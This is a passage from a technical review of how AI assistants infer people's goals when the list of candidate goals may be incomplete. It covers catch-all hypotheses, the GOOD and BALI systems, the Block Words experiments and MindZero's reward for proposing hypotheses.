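The table shows several ways to treat the catch-all when the list contains tea, coffee and noodles. The catch-all's prior is .08, except in the row with a fixed share.

| Treatment of "something else" | Its posterior | Tea's posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0 | .54 |
| Likelihood of random actions (.0025) | .01 | .54 |
| Likelihood for people in general (.0499) | .18 | .45 |
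| Correct average over unlisted goals (.394) | .63 | .20 |
| Fixed share of .10 | .10 | .49 |
| Any likelihood from 0 to 1 | 0 to .81 | .10 to .54 |

**A generic likelihood** doesn't depend on a particular goal. One option is to assume the person chose at random among 20 possible actions at each of two steps, which gives the sequence a probability of 1/400, far too low to help. A better option is the denominator of Bayes' rule, .0499, which is the probability that anyone in the kitchen would do this, whatever their goal. It is still too low because most of the people it averages over want tea, coffee or noodles. With the payoffs used earlier, making tea is worthwhile when the probability that the person wants it is above .429, so an assistant using this likelihood would still make the tea.

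**A reserved share** sets aside some of the posterior for unlisted goals, whatever the person does. A system could base the share on its own record. De Canson makes a similar point about physicists, who may have grounds for doubting current theories if they know how many earlier ones were abandoned. If three in ten of an assistant's past lists lacked the true goal, it would reserve .30, which lowers tea to .38 and makes waiting the better choice. But the same share applies when the list is complete, where it would lower the hot-water bottle from .60 to .42. Keeping separate records for behaviour that the listed goals explain well and behaviour that they explain badly would reduce this problem.

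**Leaving the entry unnormalised** means reporting only how the listed goals compare with one another. Wenmackers and Romeijn call this the "silent" version of open-minded Bayesianism. In their "vocal" version, the catch-all has a prior and a likelihood, but these are symbols without values, so the probabilities of the listed goals can't be calculated either. Tea is five-thirds as probable as coffee in both versions. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their method gives only beliefs that are conditional on the truth being on the list. An assistant deciding whether to make tea needs to know whether it is reasonable to assume this, and the last row of the table shows how little it could say without that assumption.

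Wenmackers and Romeijn's method is more useful once someone has thought of a new goal. The new goal takes its prior from the catch-all, which the philosopher John Earman called "shaving off". If the system adds the hot-water bottle with a prior of .05, the catch-all falls from .08 to .03, and the ratios between the old goals stay the same. The system then scores the new goal on the evidence it already had, including the towel. Earman worried that later theories would get smaller and smaller priors as the catch-all ran out. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never fixing the catch-all's prior, but a system that has to make decisions can't leave it unfixed. It can set the new goal's prior from household records instead.

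A newly added goal doesn't always take its prior probability from the catch-all. De Canson distinguishes learning of a rival possibility from learning that a known one has several forms. "Make green tea" is a form of "make tea", so it should get part of that goal's prior rather than draw on the catch-all.

### The "Unspecified" goal in GOOD

GOOD (Goals for Open-ended Dialogue) is a method for assistants that learn what people want through conversation. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* describes a version in which the list of candidate goals starts with a single entry, "Unspecified". After each reply from the person, a language model role-plays a person with each listed goal in turn, and the system computes how probable the reply would be. For "Unspecified", the model role-plays a person without being given a goal. If that entry scores highest, the system prompts a language model for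 new goals, giving it the current list, the conversation and the task.

Suppose the list contains "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles", and the person says "I'd like something refreshing". Someone with no stated goal is more likely to say this than someone who wants cocoa or noodles, so the system asks for more goals. It then scores the list again and takes no action that round if "Unspecified" still scores highest. The trigger is meant to save time and money by requesting new goals only when they seem to be needed.

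The paper gives the likelihood of an utterance u as

p(u|g) = π(u, g) / Σ π(u, g′)

Here, π(u, g) is the probability that the language model gives to the utterance u when playing a person with goal g, and the sum runs over the goals on the current list. Dividing by the sum gives the posterior under a flat prior on the list. The result is not a likelihood in the usual sense, because it must add up to one across goals.

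The division would be harmless if the system then multiplied by a prior, because the constant is the same for every goal and cancels. However, the published algorithm ranks the goals directly by these scores, which gives every entry, including "Unspecified", the same prior. A goal listed in four wordings therefore gets four shares. The division also hides how well the goals fit, since three goals each get a third whether their likelihoods are all .02 or all .60. The "Unspecified" entry provides the missing point of comparison.

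### When the trigger fires in the kettle example

GOOD scores what people say, but the same comparison works for actions. A model playing a person with no stated goal still has to act as if the person wanted something, so its probability for the behaviour is roughly the average of the likelihoods under each goal, weighted by how probable it makes that goal. If those weights match the prior, the "Unspecified" likelihood is .0499 for the kettle and the towel. In the table's last row, the person has only boiled the kettle, which is assumed to have a probability of .90 under every goal.

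| Goals on the list | Best listed likelihood | "Unspecified" likelihood | Does the trigger fire? | Missing posterior mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, noodles | .02 | .0499 | Yes | .63 |
| Tea, coffee, noodles, descaling | .05 | .0499 | No, by a hair | .60 |
| Tea, coffee, hot-water bottle | .60 | .0499 | No | .08 |
| Tea, noodles (kettle only) | .90 | .90 | No, a tie | .38 |

The first and third rows show what a designer would want. In the second row, descaling stops the trigger from firing, although it is an improbable goal that explains the towel only slightly better than tea does. The comparison ignores priors, so a rare goal with a mediocre fit can block the trigger. In the last row, coffee is missing from the list and explains the kettle exactly as well as tea does. An average can't be greater than its largest value, so the trigger can fire only if some unlisted goal explains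 the behaviour better than every listed one.

The same two kinds of score could give a better test. The "Unspecified" likelihood estimates the full denominator of Bayes' rule, which a system with a short list otherwise can't compute. If Z_C is the sum of prior times likelihood over the listed goals, then

M = 1 − Z_C / p(a|unspecified)

For the second row, this gives the correct missing mass, 1 − .0199/.0499 = .60, and it is also correct for the other three rows. The calculation requires a prior for each listed goal and assumes that the role-playing model's weights match the true prior.

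The second assumption is the weak point. If the model plays a person whose goals follow the proposal rates in the kettle table, the "Unspecified" likelihood falls to .025. The trigger still fires for the list in the first row, but the estimate of M is .27 instead of .63. If the imagined person never wants a hot-water bottle, the likelihood is .0200, almost the same as for tea. The role-playing model may do better than this, because it only has to give the towel a reasonable probability, without naming the goal behind it. But it was trained on the same kind of text as the proposer, so the two probably miss some of the same goals.

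False alarms are also possible. A shopper's remark about the weather fits no goal, so a model with no stated goal may give it a higher probability than a model given the goal of buying cake. The paper's test of the scoring step is relevant here. The test used multiple-choice questions with five options. GPT-4o-mini wrote four rewordings of each option, and the resulting 20 statements served as the list of goals. The system had to work out which goal lay behind the words of the correct option.

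| Model that scores the goals | Without "Unspecified" | With "Unspecified" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.4% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.3% | 86.4% |

Adding an entry to the list can make a correct answer wrong only if that entry scores highest, so "Unspecified" outscored the right goal on between one and two per cent of questions. This is a low false-alarm rate for questions of this kind. The right goal was always on the list, so the test can't show whether the system would detect a missing goal.

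The paper's larger experiments didn't measure this either. GPT-4o-mini played shoppers with ten profiles and people with five household tasks for a robot, and raters judged the final shopping basket or the robot's actions. Human ratings did not differ significantly between GOOD and a version that kept no list of goals and only read the conversation. GOOD clearly beat a version that kept the list but asked a language model to choose the most likely goal, which is evidence for the probabilistic scoring. The comparisons are rough because there was only one run per profile and 13 to 19 human ratings in each setting.

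### Re-proposing in every round

*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) revises GOOD and formalizes it as an open-universe assistance game, in which the person has an unknown number of goals that can change during the interaction. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12, and add "don't buy dairy". So when no listed goal explains what the person does, the list may have been incomplete from the start, or the person may have changed their mind.

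The revised method has no "Unspecified" entry. In every round, a language model proposes new sets of goals from the conversation and the existing sets. The system then picks 30% of the possible pairs of sets and asks a language model which set in each pair is more likely. A clear winner gains two points and the other set loses two. The model can also call both sets likely, in which case each gains one point, or both unlikely, in which case each loses one.

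The points define a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about the rate at which a set wins. Its α is one plus the points for the set, its β is one plus the points against it, and its mean is α / (α + β). The assistant considers acting on a set if the mean is at least .85 and the variance is at most .02, and it drops sets that lose too often. Ma and colleagues don't claim that this procedure is optimal or that it converges.

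The mean is a win rate, not the probability that the person has those goals. Three clear wins with no losses give α = 7 and β = 1, so the mean is .875 and the variance .012, which passes both thresholds. If the system compared tea with coffee, noodles and descaling, tea could pass by winning against three weak alternatives, although its true posterior is .20. More comparisons also reduce the variance, even when the person has done nothing new.

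The "both unlikely" answer can help reveal a missing goal. If the language model answers that neither tea nor coffee explains the towel, both lose points, and with enough such answers no set passes. The assistant can then keep talking instead of acting. This works like a catch-all but needs no prior or likelihood. It fails if the model picks one of the two goals, as the question encourages, when neither fits.

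The experiments again used simulated people, with ten shopper profiles and four household profiles. Each method ran six times per profile, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the results as percentages. The baseline acted on the full conversation without a list of goals.

| Method | Groceries, GPT-4.1-mini | Groceries, o4-mini | Robot, GPT-4.1-mini | Robot, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.5 | 78.3 | 31.5 | 44.6 |
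| GOOD with pairwise comparisons | 80.4 | 82.7 | 66.4 | 69.2 |
| GOOD with direct prompting | 84.1 | 78.3 | 54.0 | 66.8 |

Unlike in the earlier version, human raters also preferred GOOD. They gave the version with pairwise comparisons 74.8% against 65.1% for groceries and 63.5% against 43.8% for the robot. Ma and colleagues report that human and model ratings correlated at .99 for groceries and .85 for the robot, but correlating the averages of just three methods gives the same figures, so they are little evidence of agreement on individual ratings. An explicit list seems to help, at least for the robot. It is less clear that calculating probabilities helps, since direct prompting scored higher on groceries with GPT-4.1-mini.

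If the system proposes goals again in every round, it doesn't have to detect that one is missing, but it takes longer. With GPT-4.1-mini, the robot tasks took about 14 minutes with pairwise comparisons and four minutes with the baseline. Repeated requests help only if they change what the model proposes, so each one should include what went wrong, such as that neither drinks nor noodles explain the towel.

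### Other signs of a missing goal

**A low likelihood under every listed goal** is Wenmackers and Romeijn's sign that a goal is missing. In their example, a food inspector assumes that 1% of dishes are infected in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all five are positive. The probability of this result is .0003 for a careless kitchen and one in ten billion for a careful one, so Bayes' rule makes her almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But five positives are so improbable even in a careless kitchen that she starts to suspect her test strips. Contaminated strips would always give a positive result, so if she gives all three explanations the same prior, contamination comes out 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

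A low likelihood alone doesn't show that a goal is missing, because any long sequence of actions is improbable. Ten steps that each have a probability of .5 under the correct goal have a joint probability of about .001. Wenmackers and Romeijn also require that more probable evidence was possible. Five positive tests from a careless kitchen meet this requirement, for example, because five negatives have a probability of .33, a thousand times higher. An assistant could have its planner simulate people with each listed goal, then check whether the real behaviour is much less probable than the simulated behaviour usually is. The check fails if a wrong goal happens to fit, as when Bobu and colleagues' robot concluded that people were protecting the laptop.

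**Surprise at the next action** avoids the problem with long sequences because the system checks one step at a time. Before each step, it predicts the next action by averaging over the listed goals. If boiling the kettle has a probability of .90 under every goal, the list of tea, coffee and noodles gives the towel a probability of .02 / .90 = .022. Adding descaling raises this only to .023, because the average gives descaling little weight due to its low prior. A threshold of .05 would therefore catch the case that the "Unspecified" trigger missed, before anyone pours the water.

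People also do surprising things unrelated to their goal, such as answering the phone or picking up a sock. If one step in 25 is such a detour, 56% of 20-step activities will set off at least one false alarm. A false alarm does little harm if it only leads to another request for goals, so the threshold can be fairly loose. It should be stricter if the assistant interrupts the person each time.

**Asking the person** can reveal a goal that neither the proposer nor the scoring model would have come up with. A catch-all helps the assistant decide when a question is worth the interruption and how to interpret the answer. When the person said the water wasn't for tea, the assistant with the short list became 71% sure of coffee. With a catch-all at the correct likelihood of .394, coffee gets .15 and "something else" gets .79, so it makes sense to ask what the water is for.

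## Experiments in which the full list of goals is known

Measuring how much a proposer leaves out requires knowing every possible goal. This is possible in Block Words, a word puzzle in which observers watch a video of someone stacking lettered blocks and try to guess the word early. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared inference over goals sampled from a biased proposer with exact inference over every possible word, and compared both with people's guesses.

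### The Block Words game

Participants knew only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters. The blocks could spell between 145 and 807 such words, depending on the scenario. Each of the 100 participants watched 8 of the 16 scenarios. The video paused at set points so that participants could type new guesses or remove old ones. A correct guess earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses, which discouraged long lists. To compare people with the models, the researchers gave each of a participant's n guesses a probability of 1/n.

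The researchers discarded 175 of the 800 responses because the participant never changed their guesses or only added to them. Most of these participants had probably misunderstood the task, but a few may have stuck with their first idea, which is one of the habits the researchers were studying.

In some scenarios, completing the latest stack of letters was a good way to guess the player's word. In others, this strategy led to a word that no sensible player would be building, or the early moves made the wrong word seem likely. A final group of scenarios used long or uncommon words, such as "wizard" and "banish".

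After each move, the sampling algorithm proposes between 2 and 50 words using an n-gram model, a small statistical model that predicts each letter from the few letters before it. The proposer usually tries to complete the tower that the last move added to. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, it checks whether the player moved the block to reach one underneath, and otherwise it picks a tower at random. Because of this random choice, the importance weights are right only on average.

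The algorithm gives each new word an importance weight based on all the moves so far. For words kept from earlier rounds, it multiplies the old weight by the probability of the latest move. It then resamples the pool back to its original size and merges identical words.

### Agreement with people's guesses

The study measured agreement by intersection over union, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. The sampling algorithm scored .33 to .36 against people's guesses, depending on the number of samples, and did best with only two. Exact inference scored .31, and the proposals without the planner's scoring reached .30 to .32. Random halves of the participants agreed with each other at .44, so the best model predicted people's guesses less well than another group of people did.

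The gaps between the methods are small, and the sampling algorithm had more settings to tune than exact inference. The scenarios with a tempting but irrational guess give clearer evidence. In one, the player puts "m" on top of "f", which makes "make" and "fake" less likely than "take". People, exact inference and the sampling algorithm adjusted to this, but the proposals alone did not.

The match with people also depended on the prior. Raw word frequencies gave a much poorer match, and drawing more samples didn't make up for it. The best match came from flattening the frequencies with a temperature of 4, which means taking the fourth root of each and rescaling. A word that is 10,000 times rarer in print is then only ten times less probable as an answer. People apparently expect someone who sets a puzzle to choose words differently from someone who writes a newspaper. If text frequency is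 a poor prior even for a word game, it is unlikely to be a good one for everyday goals, such as what someone wants to do with a kettle.

### The word "chump"

In one scenario the goal was "chump", and the researchers chose the moves so that "jump" and "hump" would look likely. Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability by the tenth move, although it had a lower prior than the more common words. Most people didn't think of it until the twelfth and last move. The sampling algorithm and the proposals alone, each using two samples, also largely missed it until then.

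A low prior multiplies a word's score by a small number in every run, and strong evidence can outweigh that. But when a word is rarely proposed, it is missing from most runs, and evidence can't raise its probability in those. Suppose the proposer suggests "chump" 1% of the time at some move. Two samples will miss it in 98% of runs, so unless an earlier round has already found it, its average probability at that move can't exceed .02, however well it fits the evidence. Fifty samples would still miss it in about 60% of runs.

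This is the problem in the hot-water bottle example, measured here against a real exact posterior instead of an invented one. People also seem to consider only a handful of words and overlook good ones that don't come to mind, so a system that closely matches human guesses may share this weakness.

### When sampling did better than exact inference

The sampling algorithm approximates exact inference, so one would expect it to be less accurate. The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the true word. The simple planner searches outwards in every direction. The guided planner uses estimates of the distance to the goal and updates its plan after every move instead of every other move.

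| Method | True word's probability, simple planner | Seconds per move | True word's probability, guided planner | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | .153 | 7.31 | .186 | 37.95 |
| Sampling, 2 words | .177 | 0.08 | .186 | 0.32 |
| Sampling, 10 words | .178 | 0.26 | .191 | 1.18 |
| Sampling, 50 words | .178 | 0.95 | .203 | 4.73 |

Across all sample sizes, sampling gave the true word a probability between .171 and .178 with the simple planner, and between .186 and .204 with the guided one. By this measure, it was at least as accurate as exact inference, and with 50 samples it took about an eighth as long.

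Chance explains part of this. The paper reports the two-sample result twice, apparently with the same settings, as .177 and .153, and the lower figure is no better than exact inference. But with ten or more samples, both sets of results fall between .173 and .183, so the advantage is probably real.

Sampling may have had an advantage because the biased proposal made up for a badly fitting model. The simple planner has a limited search budget, so it may judge too many words to be plausible. The proposer favors words that complete the towers the player is building, and the planner may not use that information enough. Leaving words off the list multiplies the probability of each remaining word by 1/(1 − M), where M is the posterior mass of the omitted words. If the list covers half of the computed posterior but contains the true word 70% of the time, the true word's average probability rises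 by a factor of about .7/.5 = 1.4. The results fit this explanation loosely, because the advantage of sampling shrank from .018–.025 to 0–.018 with the better planner.

Another reason may be that the measure, the average probability given to the true answer, rewards overconfidence even when the exact posterior is perfect. In the kettle example, if people's goals follow the true posterior, exact inference scores .42 on average. Dropping noodles and descaling from the list raises the average to .45, even though it gives two real possibilities zero probability. Always giving the hot-water bottle a probability of 1 would score .60. A logarithmic score would penalise such omissions heavily.

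The study doesn't separate these explanations. A follow-up could draw words from the prior and have the planner play the game, which would make the exact posterior correct by construction. Any remaining advantage for sampling would then have to come from the measure. Until someone tries this, a biased proposal isn't a reliable way to repair a bad model, because it helps only when the bias happens to offset the model's errors. Improving the planner raised exact inference to .186, more than sampling achieved with the simple planner.

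When estimated from the proposals alone, the true word's mean probability was .145 with two samples and .146 with fifty, while the standard deviation fell from .171 to .035. Drawing more samples therefore gives a better estimate of how often the model proposes the word, but not of the word's posterior probability.

### Cooking with and without a list of recipes

The robot from the Italian dinner example uses a system called BALI (Bidirectional Action–Language Inference). Ghose and colleagues tested it with a simulated cook who prepared one of 30 recipes, such as a stew or a smoothie, and stated two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast". The robot had the full list of recipes in the closed condition, while a language model had to propose the dishes in the open condition. Each condition had 967 trials, and the comparison included GOOD, the dialogue-based method with the "Unspecified"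 goal.

| Method | Right goal ranked first, open | Right goal ranked first, closed | Right goal in top three, open | Right goal in top three, closed | Unneeded steps, open | Unneeded steps, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 56.7% | 49.1% | 89.8% | 82.1% | 13.4 | 5.0 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| BALI with questions | 75.2% | 64.0% | 98.8% | 90.3% | 4.1 | 1.6 |

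The percentages are shares of the steps in each interaction. BALI and GOOD ranked the right goal first about equally often in the open condition when BALI asked no questions. BALI had a larger advantage in choosing helpful actions, where GOOD was at a disadvantage because it uses only what the person says, not what they do.

Both systems were less likely to have the right goal in their top three when given the full list, which is odd because a complete list always includes the right goal. The two conditions probably don't count a right answer in the same way. With the list, the robot must pick one of 30 recipes, but without it the robot can say "fruit oatmeal", and the paper's definition of accuracy leaves unclear how closely this must match the actual recipe. The number of unneeded steps is easier to compare, and it fell by more than half for both systems when the robot had the list.

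BALI's scores are also ratings from a language-model judge, not posteriors in the usual sense. The judge rates how well each proposed goal fits the person's actions and preferences, and in the open condition it also rates how useful each action would be for each goal. The system applies Bayes' rule only to predict how an answer to a question would change its beliefs. The judge could therefore rate dishes low because they are unusual, even when the proposer suggests them.

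Still, the right goal was in BALI's top three at 98.1% of steps in the open condition, so if the matching was sound, it was missing from the proposals at no more than 1.9%. The dishes were ordinary, and a language model had written the preferences after seeing the recipes, so this is weak evidence about rare goals like the hot-water bottle.

In the closed condition, where the list of goals is complete, BALI still ranked the wrong recipe first at more than a third of the steps, partly because many recipes begin the same way. Giving it examples of how people carry out each recipe and letting it ask questions raised its score to 95.0%. Omitting the true goal is therefore only one source of error, and a poor model of how people pursue their goals can matter as much.

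*Computational Models of Goal Inference in Open-Ended Domains* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, is a smaller cooking study that compared people's guesses about goals with Bayesian models in a domain called Recipe-Graph. The two correlated, which supports the Bayesian account of how people judge goals, but the study didn't test how a language model proposes them.

### Language models that propose mental states

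AutoToM and thought tracing are closer to systems people might use, because a language model both proposes the hypotheses and helps score them. Both papers report experiments that remove a component to see what it contributes, but none of these experiments removes or replaces the proposer.

In AutoToM, Zhang and colleagues removed the step that discards unlikely hypotheses before the full calculation. Accuracy across five benchmarks was 80.2% without the step and 80.9% with it, and removing it increased token use by 53%. So discarding hypotheses mostly saved computation and seldom removed one that mattered. The result can't show how often the right hypothesis was never proposed. The paper acknowledges that the system sometimes proposes hypotheses unrelated to the question.

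Thought tracing, a method by Kim and colleagues, keeps four hypotheses and updates them after each action a person takes. Weighting the hypotheses equally, rather than by how well each explains the action, lowered scores by 0 to 9 percentage points. Removing the step that works out what the person could see lowered scores by up to 21 points. Scoring helped, but the information used to generate the hypotheses often mattered more.

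The system may count the latest action twice, as it did when the hot-water bottle's probability rose to .976. The language model sees the latest action when it writes new hypotheses, and the system then weights them by the likelihood of that same action. It doesn't divide by the proposal rate, because most companies don't reveal the probabilities it would need. When the four hypotheses share too many words, the system paraphrases them, which makes the list look more varied but doesn't necessarily add a new idea.

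Kim and colleagues also read through the method's mistakes on MMToM-QA, the benchmark about a person searching a house, and found a bias common to all the models. If the person kept coming across an object and leaving it where it was, the models often proposed that object as the goal. A sensible person would have picked it up, so repeatedly passing it is evidence for a different goal. GPT-4o on its own chose the right goal only 39.8% of the time, even though each question offers just two answers. A score below 50% suggests that something consistently misled the model.

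### Whether the list contains the right answer

Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, predict where a pedestrian, vehicle or robot is heading from the first part of its path, without a language model. Their system receives a list of possible destinations, which is assumed to include the true one. Even then, they warn, trackers based on Kalman filters (a standard way to estimate a moving object's position from noisy measurements) can lock onto one destination while two are still equally likely, and can't recover. If the true destination were missing, such a tracker would probably become just as confident in a wrong one. Deleting the true destination from the list would test this, and the same test would work on a language model's proposals.

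When a language model writes the list of hypotheses, it may never propose the right one, and scoring then can't select it. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) gives a clear example, although its hypotheses were rules instead of goals. It used language models to propose and revise rules in a puzzle about opening five boxes. DeepSeek V3.2 didn't discover the true rule even when it could see everything relevant, so the researchers left the model out of the harder version.

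*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) is closer to goal inference. As a person walks between rooms, a language model writes hypotheses about which restaurant they prefer, along with a prior and likelihoods. The setting is small enough for the paper to also compute an ideal answer. Since the language model supplies all three parts, a gap between its answer and the ideal one wouldn't by itself show which part caused it.

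### Training the proposer to leave out less

Most of these systems use whatever proposals the language model happens to make. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train the proposer instead. The model lists several hypotheses with a probability s(g) beside each, and receives the reward

Σ s(g) · log( p(g) · p(a|g) ) − Σ s(g) · log s(g)

The first sum favours hypotheses that are plausible and explain the actions, and the second favours spreading probability over several of them. For a given list, the reward is highest when the stated probabilities equal the posterior over that list. This maximum is log Z_C, where Z_C is the sum of prior times likelihood over the listed goals. Since Z_C = Z · (1 − M) and Z doesn't depend on the list, the maximum rises as the missing posterior mass M falls. In the kettle example, the maximum for tea, coffee and noodles is log .0184 = −4.0, and adding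 the hot-water bottle raises it to log .0484 = −3.0.

So the reward encourages complete lists without anyone having to know what a complete list contains. But listing "make tea" in three wordings would also raise the reward if each got the full prior for tea. Training can't reinforce a goal that the model never proposes. In household settings, MindZero also uses a language model to estimate the likelihoods, and that model may make the same mistakes as the proposer.

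The trained models did better than slower methods that run Bayesian inference for each question, both in a grid world and in a simulated household. In the grid world, a person wants to bring together two coloured blocks, so every possible pair could be listed. The study measured correct answers and how much a helper sped up the task, but not how often the right pair was missing from the model's list.

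### How far small worlds resemble open conversation

The proposer in Block Words is very different from a current language model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built it from the same flattened word frequencies as the prior, so words that were common under the proposer were also common under the scoring model. A language model's proposals have no such built-in match with a household's prior. The language model's errors could be larger, or smaller if it makes better use of the scene, and the n-gram results don't show which.

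The game also avoids several problems that arise in conversation. Each word has one spelling, so the system never has to decide whether two entries are the same goal. The player keeps a single goal throughout, as does the simulated cook in BALI's tests, who never makes a mistake. Observers also know what kind of goal to look for, whereas someone watching a person in a kitchen doesn't know whether the goal involves the kettle, the towel or neither.

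The averages also depend on the choice of scenarios. The researchers designed some to suit the proposer and others to mislead it, and a different mix of 16 scenarios could have changed the ranking of the methods.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested, as a next step, extracting statistics from large language models about which subgoals go together. Researchers could also use Block Words to test a language model's proposals directly, by asking the model for possible goal words after each move and adding up the exact posterior probability of the words it leaves out. None of these studies reports that total. It would partly reflect how well the model handles individual letters, which has little to do with understanding why people do household tasks such as carrying towels to a bedroom.
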